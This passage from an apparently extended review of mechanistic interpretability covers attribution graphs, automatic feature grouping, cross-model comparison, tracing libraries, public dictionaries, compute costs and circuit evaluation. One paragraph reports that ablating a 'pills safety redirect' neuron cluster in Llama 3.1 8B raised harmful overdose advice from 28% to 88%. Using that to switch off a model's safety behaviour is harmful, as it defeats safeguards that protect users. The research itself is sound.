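An attribution graph has a similar layout, with prompt tokens at the bottom and candidate output tokens at the top, but its nodes are individual features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source library for making these graphs, which people can also use without writing code on the website Neuronpedia. The interface has four panels:

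- The main panel contains the whole graph, with each feature placed by its layer and token position.
- A list of connections gives the nodes that most affect the selected node and those it most affects, with the weight of each edge.
- A feature panel contains the texts that activate the selected feature most strongly and the output tokens it most promotes or suppresses.
- A separate workspace holds the nodes that the user has pinned, which the user can label and arrange into groups.

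In graphs that include attention, triangles mark attention nodes and circles mark transcoder features, as Lin and colleagues explain.

To read a graph, a reader starts at an output token, finds its largest incoming edges, reads the example texts for the features they come from, and repeats this further down. In the Dallas graph, this leads from "Austin" to features that promote "Austin", then to "Texas" features, and finally to the token "Dallas". A positive edge raises the target's activation and a negative edge lowers it.

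By default, the library traces back from the ten most likely output tokens, or from fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability. It can also trace the difference between two tokens' logits, which removes most features that promote both tokens equally.

The pruning threshold affects the displayed graph even more. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses graphs of about 585 features at a node threshold of 0.7 and of 40 to 80 features at 0.4. The prompts differed, but all the graphs came from Gemma 2 2B.

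### Grouping nodes by hand

Even a heavily pruned graph is hard to follow feature by feature, so researchers group features into supernodes. For example, Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and spellings, but on this prompt only the word's initial D matters. All three promote the same later features, so they belong in one supernode for this prompt.

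This kind of grouping depends on the prompt and the claim a researcher wants to illustrate. One feature in the researchers' "Michael Jordan" group responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried clustering features automatically, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. Fully annotating a graph by hand can take one or two hours.

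### Automatic groups and labels

*ADAG*, from researchers at Stanford and the non-profit lab Transluce, groups MLP neurons by what they do in a set of related prompts. Each neuron gets two profiles per prompt. The input profile lists how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile lists how much the neuron contributed to each likely output token. For two neurons, let *a* be the cosine similarity of their input profiles and *b* that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. Their overall similarity on that prompt is the harmonic mean:

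$$s = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

If two neurons respond to the same tokens (*a* = 0.9) but promote mostly different outputs (*b* = 0.1), their similarity is only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If they push the outputs in opposite directions, their similarity is zero. ADAG averages these scores over the prompts where both neurons appear and feeds the averages to a clustering algorithm. The user has to choose the number of clusters, which was 64 for the state capitals.

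One language model then writes descriptions of each cluster, and another predicts the cluster's profiles from them. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values. On eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, while a human expert's averaged 0.78 and 0.65. However, ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts for each automatic description.

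ADAG also examined a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Switching off a cluster of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the share of responses containing harmful advice from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the responses became incoherent. Switching off another cluster, labelled "urgent medication reminders", eliminated the harmful advice, but that cluster seems to be involved in following instructions in general. A label can therefore fit the prompts in the dataset and still be wrong about what the cluster does.

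Probe prompting uses extra prompts instead of clustering. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, have a language model write four or five variations on the original prompt, and measure where each feature is most active in them. One feature peaks on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which suggests that it detects that word. In the variations it also peaks on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the method labels it "Say (capital)". Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles:

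- It detects one particular word.
- It responds to a family of related words.
- It is active diffusely across the prompt, perhaps representing a relationship.
- It promotes a word that is about to appear.

Features with the same role and name form a group.

On the Dallas graph, this put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups. To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo suppressed those for another state and amplified those for Texas. The model's answer changed to "Austin" for 40 of 49 states, compared with 38 when they amplified hand-made Texas groups and none with random features. Swaps succeeded 73% of the time over all pairs of states, but only 19% for painters' first names. These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use, because the researchers searched for the best steering strength and combination of groups for each pair. The same kind of search with random features almost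 never worked, which is good evidence that the groups capture something real.

Patel and colleagues' method is even simpler. They give GPT-5 mini a description of each feature and ask it to sort the features into groups, starting with the 50 most influential. They compared the results with 15 hand-annotated graphs. In one test, a language model was given a group's description and had to pick which of ten features belonged to that group. It was right 67% of the time for human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic method because that method forms its groups from the same kind of descriptions that the language model is given. When the test used texts instead of features, the human and automatic groups did equally well.

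The method also found a group for the unstated state or country in 97 of 100 questions about capitals, for about five cents per graph. However, it ignores layers, positions and edges, and its labels for arithmetic were too coarse to capture the known mechanism. Its main advantage is that it can be used on many graphs. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had another model pick ten for review, and found two interesting. In one, river features were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt didn't mention water.

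### What a tidy picture leaves out

The hand-made Dallas graph on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five groups. Birardi and Paulo report that only 30% of the influence from the prompt to the output passes through these features, and only 53% through their own set of 458. The rest passes through features outside the groups or through error nodes. An arrow between two groups combines many edges, so positive and negative effects can cancel out.

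*The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by researchers from five organisations, describes further gaps. An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. Features can also split a geometric structure into separate pieces. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs of addition show separate features for particular combinations of digits. Graphs are also less useful for finding out what prevented a different answer than for explaining why the model gave the answer it did.

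### Putting two models side by side

Displays from two models need common axes to be compared. Layers can be matched by relative depth, which is 0.5 for both layer 17 of a 34-layer model and layer 63 of a 126-layer model. The prompts should be the same, but the models may split them into different tokens, so it is safer to align positions by word, for example at the last token of "Colosseum". Both models should also answer correctly, or the comparison will mix a difference in mechanism with a difference in knowledge.

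A token's rank depends on the size of the model's vocabulary, so rank 500 is in the top 1% of 50,000 tokens but in the top 0.2% of 250,000. One solution is to rank only the words that are single tokens in both models. Patching effects need a common scale too, such as the share of each model's logit difference that a swap recovers. Attribution graphs also need similar dictionaries and the same pruning settings.

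An analysis of 99 attribution graphs from Neuronpedia shows how much these choices matter. It used circuit-motifs, a community tool that Lin and colleagues featured on Neuronpedia's blog. The tool counts how often each pattern of connections among three nodes occurs in a graph and compares this with the counts in 1,000 randomly rewired versions. Each pattern's score, $Z_i$, is its count minus the random average, divided by the standard deviation of the random counts. One pattern was unusually common in all 99 graphs. In this pattern, one node affects another both directly and through a third, as "Dallas" affects "Austin" both directly and through "Texas".

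The raw scores mostly reflected size, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between this pattern's score and the number of edges. Dividing each graph's scores by their overall magnitude removed the correlation:

$$p_i = \frac{Z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j Z_j^2}}$$

The normalised profiles for one prompt in Claude Haiku, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B had cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.91. The average profiles for different kinds of task were at least as similar, so the similarity between models may reflect a structure common to attribution graphs in general rather than how models solve a particular problem. The remaining differences cannot be attributed to the models either, because changing only the pruning threshold on a single graph produced similarities between 0.84 and 0.99.

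## Which open-weight models can be traced, and with what tools?

Two models' traces can be meaningfully compared only if the tracing method works the same way in both. The ledger in the first section is based on a model with one residual stream, blocks that only add to it, and ordinary attention in every layer. Many open-weight models differ from this design in at least one way. Some differences make a tracing method fail, while others only change how its numbers should be interpreted.

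### How architectures differ

Where a model normalises matters more for tracing than whether it uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm, because researchers can freeze the divisor in either. In most current models, each block normalises its input and adds its raw output to the residual stream. OLMo 2 normalises the output of each attention block and MLP before adding it. The final vector is still a sum, but splitting an attention block's contribution into heads requires freezing a second divisor. OpenAI's original GPT normalises the residual stream after every addition, which rescales everything earlier blocks added, so the blocks' outputs no longer sum to the final vector. The change history of TransformerLens (*A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*), one of the main software libraries for tracing, mentions both the OLMo 2 and original GPT designs.

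Llama, Gemma and Qwen use gated MLPs, which multiply two intermediate vectors entry by entry. A neuron's activation can therefore be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so a description based only on its highest activations may miss half of what it does. Attribution methods also need a rule for dividing credit between the two factors, such as the equal split in the R-lens and RelP. Contextual decomposition has a similar problem. It splits every activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and carries both through the model, but multiplying two such sums produces mixed terms that belong to neither part. Seth and colleagues describe their treatment of these terms as an approximation. They say the same of their treatment of rotary position embeddings, which encode a token's position by rotating queries and keys.

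In many recent models, several attention heads share one set of keys and values. Patching a shared value vector changes every head in the group, so it can't isolate the effect of one head. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, version 2.6 added an option to give each head its own copy of the keys and values. DeepSeek's models and GLM-4.7-Flash also compress keys and values into shorter vectors. TransformerLens ignored a position-encoding setting when reconstructing this kind of attention, which caused errors of about 0.005 until the developers added GLM-4.7-Flash and noticed the mismatch.

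GPT-J and the Pythia models have parallel blocks, in which a layer's attention block and MLP take the same input and their outputs are added to the residual stream together. The residual stream is still a sum of component outputs, but the MLP doesn't receive the output of the attention block in its own layer. In the two-layer example from the first section, this removes two of the 15 edges and reduces the number of routes from 16 to 9. A circuit in which a head passes information to the MLP of the same layer therefore has no exact counterpart in these models.

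In mixture-of-experts models, a small change in the router's input can abruptly replace one expert with another. Attribution patching can't predict the effect of such a switch, because its gradients only account for changes that leave the selection of experts the same. Rounding errors can also cause a switch. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that logit errors in half-precision tests of Mixtral had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Errors of that size hardly matter for a logit difference of 3.5, but they could hide the effect of a minor component.

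Some models replace attention in some or all layers. Qwen3.5 mixes ordinary attention layers with layers that keep a running summary of the text, and Mamba has no ordinary attention. Without attention weights, researchers can't split a layer's contribution by head and source token in the usual way. Readouts and patches of the residual stream still work, as do Jacobian lenses, which need only gradients. For Mamba-2, TransformerLens can compute an "effective attention" matrix to compare with a transformer's attention patterns. Its support for such models is experimental, and its standard benchmark doesn't cover them because its tests rely on a transformer's structure.

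Not every model has a single residual stream. DeepSeek-V4-Flash keeps several and mixes them, so a tracing method has to specify which stream or combination it reads. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists explanations of sparse attention and gated residuals added in August, along with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Tencent's Hy4-preview. As designs change, tools that assume a fixed one will probably need regular repairs.

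### When a lens doesn't carry over

The logit lens needs no fitting, so it is the natural first thing to try on a new model. But Belrose and colleagues found that it fails entirely on BLOOM and OPT, two families from 2022. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues' summary of these results, the covariance of the hidden states (how their coordinates vary together) differs more between layers that are further apart, so the unembedding may fit early layers badly.

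A lens is fitted to one set of weights, and further training changes those weights. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) studied whether models that give in to a wrong majority still represent an unstated fact behind their original answer. They used ready-made Jacobian lenses for Qwen and Llama, but the available Gemma lens was fitted to the base model. So they refitted it on the instruction-tuned Gemma-4-E4B, using 100 text sequences, and kept the base model's lens only as a secondary check.

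Neither of Ni and Zou's two rules for choosing which layers to read worked on every model. The first selected every layer where the J-lens found the known intermediate fact at least half the time. This gave layers 23 to 30 of 32 in Qwen3.5-4B, but only layer 62 of 64 in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, and the logit lens did equally well at that layer. They then wrote a second rule that required the J-lens to beat the logit lens. It selected layers 52 to 55 of 64 in Qwen3.6-27B and 17 to 23 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, but none in Gemma, so they used the first rule there.

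The ranges for Qwen3.6-27B (0.81 to 0.86 in relative depth) and Llama (0.53 to 0.72) don't overlap, although part of this difference may come from Llama's different prompt format. Reading two models at the same relative depth can therefore mean comparing a layer where the lens works with one where it doesn't. It is safer to find the readable layers in each model first, using prompts that have known intermediate steps and aren't part of the comparison.

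### Looped transformers

Looped transformers apply the same layers several times before producing a token. Wang and Reid (September 2026) tested the J-lens on two of them in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. Ouro-2.6B runs its entire stack of 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 has two opening layers, a core of four layers that ran 16 times in this study, and two closing layers. Wang and Reid treated each application of a layer as a separate layer, which gave Ouro 192 layers and Huginn 68. Ordinary recording code would have kept only the values from the last repetition, without any warning.

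The lens for Ouro showed only punctuation throughout the first three loops with the usual target, the vector at the end of the model. When Wang and Reid used the end of each loop as the target instead, the lens showed meaningful concepts from the second loop onwards, so the usual target had missed concepts that were already present in the second and third loops.

The failure appears with the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", whose unstated middle step is Italy. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, the fitted map preserved "Italy" across 39 layers. In Ouro, it preserved "Italy" to the end of the same loop but not from the middle of the second loop to the middle of the third, even though the model represented it at both points. Yet the map's predicted vector was closer to the real one across Ouro's loop boundary (cosine similarity 0.31 to 0.45) than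 in Qwen (0.19), so a good match between whole vectors is a poor test of whether a lens preserves a particular concept.

The likely cause is that Ouro's training required a usable prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop converts its results into a form that the unembedding can read, and the next loop converts them back with nonlinear operations that one averaged matrix can't approximate. Huginn's training didn't require this. In Huginn, the lens worked over about two repetitions whichever target Wang and Reid chose, so the target must be close to the layer being read.

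Interventions also have to account for the boundaries between loops. In Ouro, a change must be applied in every remaining loop, because each loop tends to rebuild the original content. In Huginn, changing only the last couple of loops worked as well as changing all of them.

### Libraries for running the model

Most open-weight models are available on the website Hugging Face, whose Transformers library contains code for running them. Tracing libraries used to either rewrite this code or run it unchanged. TransformerLens rewrote each architecture in a common format, so the same analysis ran on every supported model, but adding an architecture took considerable work and the rewritten version could differ slightly from the original. The library nnsight runs the original code and lets researchers read or change intermediate values.

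Running the original code also causes problems, because the same part has different names in different models and updates can change what a layer returns (Dumas, 2025, *nnterp*). One update to Hugging Face's library changed the output format of Llama and Qwen layers, which caused silent bugs in many experiments. nnterp, which is built on nnsight, gives the parts uniform names and checks each model when it loads, for example that attention weights sum to 1 and that an intervention changes the output. Dumas lists 26 tested model classes, but access to attention weights was still unfinished for four of them, including GPT-OSS.

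Researchers can run nnsight experiments on the remote service NDIF when a model is too large for their own hardware. The website Neuronpedia announced in January 2026 that it also uses nnsight to run several models, including Llama 3.3 70B.

TransformerLens has since adopted the second approach. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the April 2026 release, which wraps the Hugging Face code in a small adapter for each architecture. It started with 48 architectures, up from about two dozen model families in version 2.0, and covers more than 9,000 models. No one has tested all of them. That summer, the developers checked new adapters for MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.7-Flash on tiny models with random weights, and listed the full-size versions as awaiting tests on larger hardware.

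TransformerLens version 3 also changes a default that affects direct logit attribution. Earlier versions automatically multiplied the normalisation's learned weights into the neighbouring matrices, but version 3 leaves the original weights unchanged. Code written for the old default can therefore give wrong contributions without an error message, unless the user turns on a compatibility mode, as the migration guide advises. For mixture-of-experts models, the advice is to leave the weights unprocessed, because processing adds small errors that can change which experts the router selects.

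A newer option is interp-engine, which Neuronpedia built for its own website and released in August. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports that it offers 34 standard places to read or change values, has been checked on more than 50 models, and ran a Jacobian lens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash about seven times as fast as Hugging Face's library. The checks compared interp-engine's values with those from other tools and uncovered errors in several of those tools. It is therefore sensible to run a few prompts through two libraries before attributing a difference to the models.

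### Libraries for circuits and attribution graphs

CircuitKIT, from Seth and colleagues, combines 13 methods for finding circuits. They tested six of these on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Three are edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP-IG and ACDC, and the others are:

- EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that follows a path adapted to the model, at about twice the cost.
- IBCircuit trains a mask that keeps as few units as possible while preserving the model's performance.
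- CD-T uses contextual decomposition.

The last two don't need a second prompt for comparison. Seth and colleagues tested the other seven methods, including RelP, only on GPT-2 with the indirect-object task. This limit applies to the toolkit's versions, not the methods themselves, since Arora and colleagues used RelP on Llama and Gemma. CircuitKIT can search for circuits in any model that version 2 of TransformerLens can load. Support for version 3 is still planned, so CircuitKIT can't yet search the newest architectures.

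*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the attribution-graph library circuit-tracer, used examples from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The library can now load most Hugging Face models through nnsight, but Hanna and colleagues call this option experimental, and say it is slower and less memory-efficient than the default, TransformerLens. To build a graph, circuit-tracer also needs transcoders trained on the model.

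*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) fills part of this gap with a library that trains cross-layer transcoders on several chips at once, generates descriptions of the features, and passes the result to circuit-tracer. The graphs hold attention constant, so like Anthropic's original graphs, they don't show how the model computes its attention patterns.

### Which dictionaries exist?

Researchers call a trained set of features a dictionary. The table lists the main public dictionaries for recent model families. It draws on Neuronpedia's catalogue, the list that Hanna and colleagues maintain, and Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

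| Models | Released dictionaries |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B, 9B, 27B) | Gemma Scope: SAEs on all layers of the 2B and 9B models and some layers of the 27B; transcoders and two CLTs for the 2B |
| Gemma 3 (270M to 27B) | Gemma Scope 2: SAEs and transcoders at every size, and some CLTs |
| Gemma 4 | SAEs |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama Scope: SAEs, with a sequel for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 |
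| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoders and a CLT |
| Llama 3.3 70B | SAE from Goodfire |
| Qwen3 (0.6B to 14B) | Transcoders, separate SAEs, and Lorsa for the 1.7B |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 | SAEs |
| OLMo 3 (7B, 32B) | SAEs |
| GPT-OSS 20B | SAEs and a CLT |

Alibaba, which develops Qwen, has also released a set called Qwen Scope. Many sets cover only the base model or only the instruction-tuned one, which raises the same question as the Gemma lens did. To address this in Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind further trained each base-model SAE on the instruction-tuned model. Hanna and colleagues instead provide a demonstration that applies base-model transcoders to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B.

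Llama 3.3 70B is the largest model in the table, but it has only an SAE, which doesn't replace the MLPs. The largest models available for attribution graphs are Gemma 3 27B, with a transcoder at each layer, and GPT-OSS 20B, with a CLT. The list in circuit-tracer has no transcoders for Pythia or OLMo, so including those families in a comparison requires training transcoders or working with components and neurons instead.

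### What does a new model cost?

Direct attribution, patching, neuron-based circuits and the logit lens need no training. If nnterp doesn't recognise an architecture, the user gives it the names of a few parts, such as the layers, the MLP and the final normalisation. After that, the only compute needed is for the runs themselves.

Backward passes account for most of the compute needed to fit a Jacobian lens. The residual stream of Qwen3.6-27B has 5,120 coordinates, so fitting on 1,000 sequences requires about five million passes, which the software runs in batches. Wang and Reid, who had one to three Nvidia B200 chips available for their experiments, fitted this lens in about three hours. Many people use fewer sequences to reduce the compute. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300, and *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for eight models, each fitted on only 25 sequences.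 The largest of these models is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose R-lens required special rules for the router, the experts and the mixing of residual streams.

By July 2026, Neuronpedia offered already fitted Jacobian lenses for 36 models, the largest a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, so researchers often don't need to fit their own.

The lens for Qwen3.6-27B has about 1.7 billion parameters, about 6% as many as the model. Reading more than the residual stream takes many more. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) calculates that a full matrix for each of six places per layer takes nearly half as many parameters as the model, and that separate maps for every attention head can take more than the model has.

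A CLT is much larger because its features write to every later layer. Draye and colleagues trained one on Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers and 2,048 coordinates, with 65,536 features per layer. Each layer needs one matrix for reading, and there are 16 × 17 / 2 = 136 pairs of layers that need a matrix for writing:

$$(16 + 136) \times 65{,}536 \times 2{,}048 \approx 20 \text{ billion parameters}$$

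This is about 16 times as many as the model has. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or 136 chip-hours. Compression cut the storage needed for activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. The number of writing matrices grows with the square of the number of layers, which helps explain why public CLTs exist mostly for small models.

| Method | Example of the initial cost | Largest open model |
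|---|---|---|
| Logit lens, patching | None | Llama 3.1 405B |
| Jacobian lens | Qwen3.6-27B: about 3 hours on one to three B200 chips | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284B) |
| SAE | Depends on how many layers it covers | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Transcoder at each layer | Grows with the number of layers | Gemma 3 27B |
| CLT | Llama 3.2 1B: 136 H100-hours; Gemma 2 9B: about 3,844 (estimate) | GPT-OSS 20B |

The last column lists public examples, not technical limits. Goodfire has collected activations from models with around a trillion parameters. Collecting activations from three billion tokens would take about a year at 100 tokens per second, so Goodfire modified software built to serve models to many users, which processes tens of thousands of tokens per second. At 20,000 tokens per second, it takes less than two days.

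## How can a trace be checked against the model?

Tools that build circuits and attribution graphs return a result for almost any prompt, even when the method has failed. To check a trace, researchers change or remove the parts of the model it identifies and measure the effect on the output.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The two scores that Arora and colleagues used for neuron circuits apply to any circuit. Faithfulness tests the circuit on its own, and completeness tests the model without it. Suppose researchers have found a circuit for prompts like the one about Dallas, with the following invented figures. The average logit difference is 3.5 in the full model and 0.5 when they ablate every unit. It is 2.8 with the circuit alone and 1.1 with only the circuit removed. The scores are then

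$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{2.8 - 0.5}{3.5 - 0.5} \approx 0.77, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{1.1 - 0.5}{3.5 - 0.5} = 0.20$$

The circuit reproduces 77% of the preference that the model's units add to the baseline (ideally 100%), and 20% of that preference remains without the circuit (ideally 0%).

Neither score is enough by itself. If a model has two attention heads that can each do the job alone, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other head can still do the job when the first is removed. If the model needs both heads, a circuit containing only one has a completeness of 0 because removing that head destroys the behaviour, but its faithfulness is also 0.

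Faithfulness can also exceed 1. A circuit that leaves out components that work against the correct answer may give a larger logit difference than the model does. If the circuit alone gave 4.1 instead of 2.8, its faithfulness would be 1.2, which is a worse match to the model than 0.9. Averaging also hides errors. A circuit that gives a logit difference of 6 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half averages 3.5, so its faithfulness is 1 even though it doesn't match the model on any prompt.

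### A common benchmark

Researchers who propose a new method often compare it with older ones on tasks and scores they choose themselves. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make these comparisons fair. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a model represents a particular variable. Both use the open models GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. Each prompt comes with fixed altered versions for patching, and a hidden test set contains names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

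In the circuit track, a method ranks the edges between components, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness *f* of the circuits formed by the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on, up to the whole model. Two scores summarise the resulting curve, where *k* is the share of edges in the circuit:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits are from behaving like the model, so 0 is best, and it is the relevant score for explaining what a model does. If a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 until they contain 10% of the edges, then match the model with a faithfulness of 1, CPR is 0.9 and CMD is 0.1. If their faithfulness instead reaches 1.5 at that point and stays near it, CPR rises to about 1.35, but CMD worsens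 to about 0.55.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reports results for the original methods and for new ones from three teams. The table gives selected CMD scores on the hidden test set.

| Method | GPT-2, indirect objects | Qwen2.5, indirect objects | Llama 3.1, indirect objects | Llama 3.1, colour questions | Llama 3.1, hard science questions |
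|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Filtered and optimised edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

The method in the last row starts from EAP-IG scores. It drops edges whose score changes sign between resamples of the training data, takes a fixed share of the edges that help the correct answer, and solves an optimisation problem to choose the final set. Another team averaged the scores of several methods and got the highest CPR on GPT-2, 2.43. A third team scored entire paths from input to output. Its method matched the best CMD on GPT-2, 0.02, but had a CMD of 0.57 on Qwen2.5 for the same task, so success on one model is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

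Scores near zero on indirect objects suggest that this task is nearly solved by the benchmark's standard, while the science questions leave plenty of room for improvement. That standard is lenient, though, because the integral gives 90% of its weight to circuits with more than a tenth of all edges, which are far larger than a person could read. The CPR scores show a different problem, which is that a circuit can favour the correct answer more strongly than the model does. EAP-IG's circuits for indirect objects in Gemma 2 scored 3.20, so on average they favoured the correct name about three times as strongly as the model, relative to the baseline.

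The benchmark also includes a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit, which lets researchers check the edges directly. The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen edge from the true circuit above a randomly chosen edge from outside it. EAP-IG scored 0.71 and plain edge attribution patching 0.73. A version of EAP-IG that varies activations instead of inputs did best, at 0.81. A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour very closely even when the method that found it often ranks wrong edges above right ones.

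The second track tests whether a method can locate a variable that a proposed algorithm would use, such as the position of the correct option in a list. The method picks out features of an activation to represent the variable. Researchers then replace those features with their values from another prompt and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Mueller and colleagues got the best results from distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activation space on examples of the desired changes. SAE features did no better than the raw coordinates of the activation. Alignment search has an advantage in this comparison because it starts with a hypothesis about the variable, which an SAE does not need. The raw coordinates are also not the MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues studied, so the result is only weak evidence about those neurons.

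### Scores that change with the ablation

All these scores depend on what researchers put in place of the units they switch off. *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation method can considerably alter a circuit's faithfulness score.

The replacement value partly determines the task. Suppose researchers take replacement values from a sentence in which a random name stands in for one of the two original names, Mary and John. According to Mueller and colleagues, the circuit then has to give the correct name a higher logit than a random one. A circuit that raised the logits of both original names would pass this test, but it would fail if the altered sentence instead swapped the roles of Mary and John.

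A circuit found with one kind of ablation can look poor when evaluated with another, even though the model is the same. In the benchmark results for indirect objects in GPT-2, edge attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it scored edges using values from altered prompts, but 0.29 when it used averages. The final evaluation used altered prompts in both cases.

This makes single scores hard to compare between papers, but a conclusion may still hold under several ablation methods. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with averages in place of zeros. Across 180 combinations of model and tasks, accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97 for circuits of attention heads and MLPs. For neuron circuits, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. These results are reassuring for tests that remove a circuit, but less relevant to faithfulness, because measuring it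 means ablating everything except the circuit, which puts the model much further from its normal state.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a perfect score doesn't show that a circuit is the only good explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained MLPs on logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that many different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. For example, a unit that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1 might compute "and", the product of the inputs or the smaller of the two, because these are the same function on inputs of 0 and 1.

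Measuring completeness rules out some of these alternatives. With two interchangeable heads, a circuit containing either one is perfectly faithful, but only a circuit with both also has a completeness of 0. Testing a wider range of inputs also helps, since an input of 0.5 would distinguish the product from the minimum. Language models take far more varied inputs than a logical function does, which should rule out more interpretations, but they also contain far more possible circuits, too many to list.

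Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If two circuits both predict the effects of changing the model, either may be good enough for controlling it. But accurate prediction is not enough to show whether two models compute an answer in the same way. If several circuits fit each model equally well, the chosen circuits may differ only because of which ones the search happened to find.

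### When later components compensate

Researchers speak of self-repair when later components make up for a removed one, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. Suppose the circuit for the Dallas prompts really does supply the full 3.0 between the baseline of 0.5 and the model's 3.5. If other components restore 70% of what is missing when the circuit is gone, the logit difference falls by only 0.9, to 2.6. Completeness is then

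$$\frac{2.6 - 0.5}{3.5 - 0.5} = 0.70$$

and the circuit seems to have missed most of the behaviour. Faithfulness doesn't have this problem, because that test switches off the backups along with everything else. A circuit with good faithfulness and poor completeness may therefore be correct, or it may have missed a second route that the model uses all the time.

Researchers can distinguish these cases by freezing other components at their original values while removing the circuit. If the loss is then much larger, the backups were reacting to the removal. Kamath and colleagues found a sign of this on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. But freezing also blocks the circuit's ordinary effects through later components, so the result measures something narrower than what the model would do without the circuit.

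Removing a large vector can shrink the divisor in the final normalisation, which enlarges every remaining contribution, so some compensation happens without a backup component.

### Replacement models that take another route

Attribution graphs describe a replacement model, which can reach the right output in a different way from the original model. Training rewards a transcoder for matching an MLP's output with few active features, not for performing the same computation.

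Even if an MLP adds two digits by a general rule, a transcoder could reproduce all 100 sums with 100 features, one for each pair of digits. Only one feature would be active at a time, so the sparsity penalty would favour this solution. The graph would then show a lookup table on every prompt, and the output would always be correct. Real attribution graphs of addition contain features that resemble entries in such a table, but the graphs alone can't show whether the original model uses one.

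A better test of a trace is to make the same change inside the original model and the corrected replacement model behind the attribution graph, then compare the effects. Comparing outputs on ordinary prompts can't show whether the trace is right either, because the corrected replacement model matches the original on its prompt by construction. In the invented example, researchers could move the MLP's input halfway from "6 + 9" to "7 + 9". Under a general rule, the output would move gradually from 15 towards 16. In the lookup table, the feature for "6 + 9" would weaken and the one for "7 + 9" might still be below its threshold, so the output could nearly vanish.

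The swap from "Texas" to "California" was a test of this kind, because the researchers made it in the original Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its success supports the part of the graph that leads from the state to its capital, but it doesn't show that every step in between matches the original model. Circuits of neurons avoid this problem for MLPs because they don't need a substitute for the MLPs.

### Information the model has but doesn't use

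A trace can also be wrong because it mistakes information in a vector for a step in the computation. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, built a case in which the two come apart. They trained small transformers with ten layers to find a digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The position *D* of the digit counts from 0 at the right, and the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

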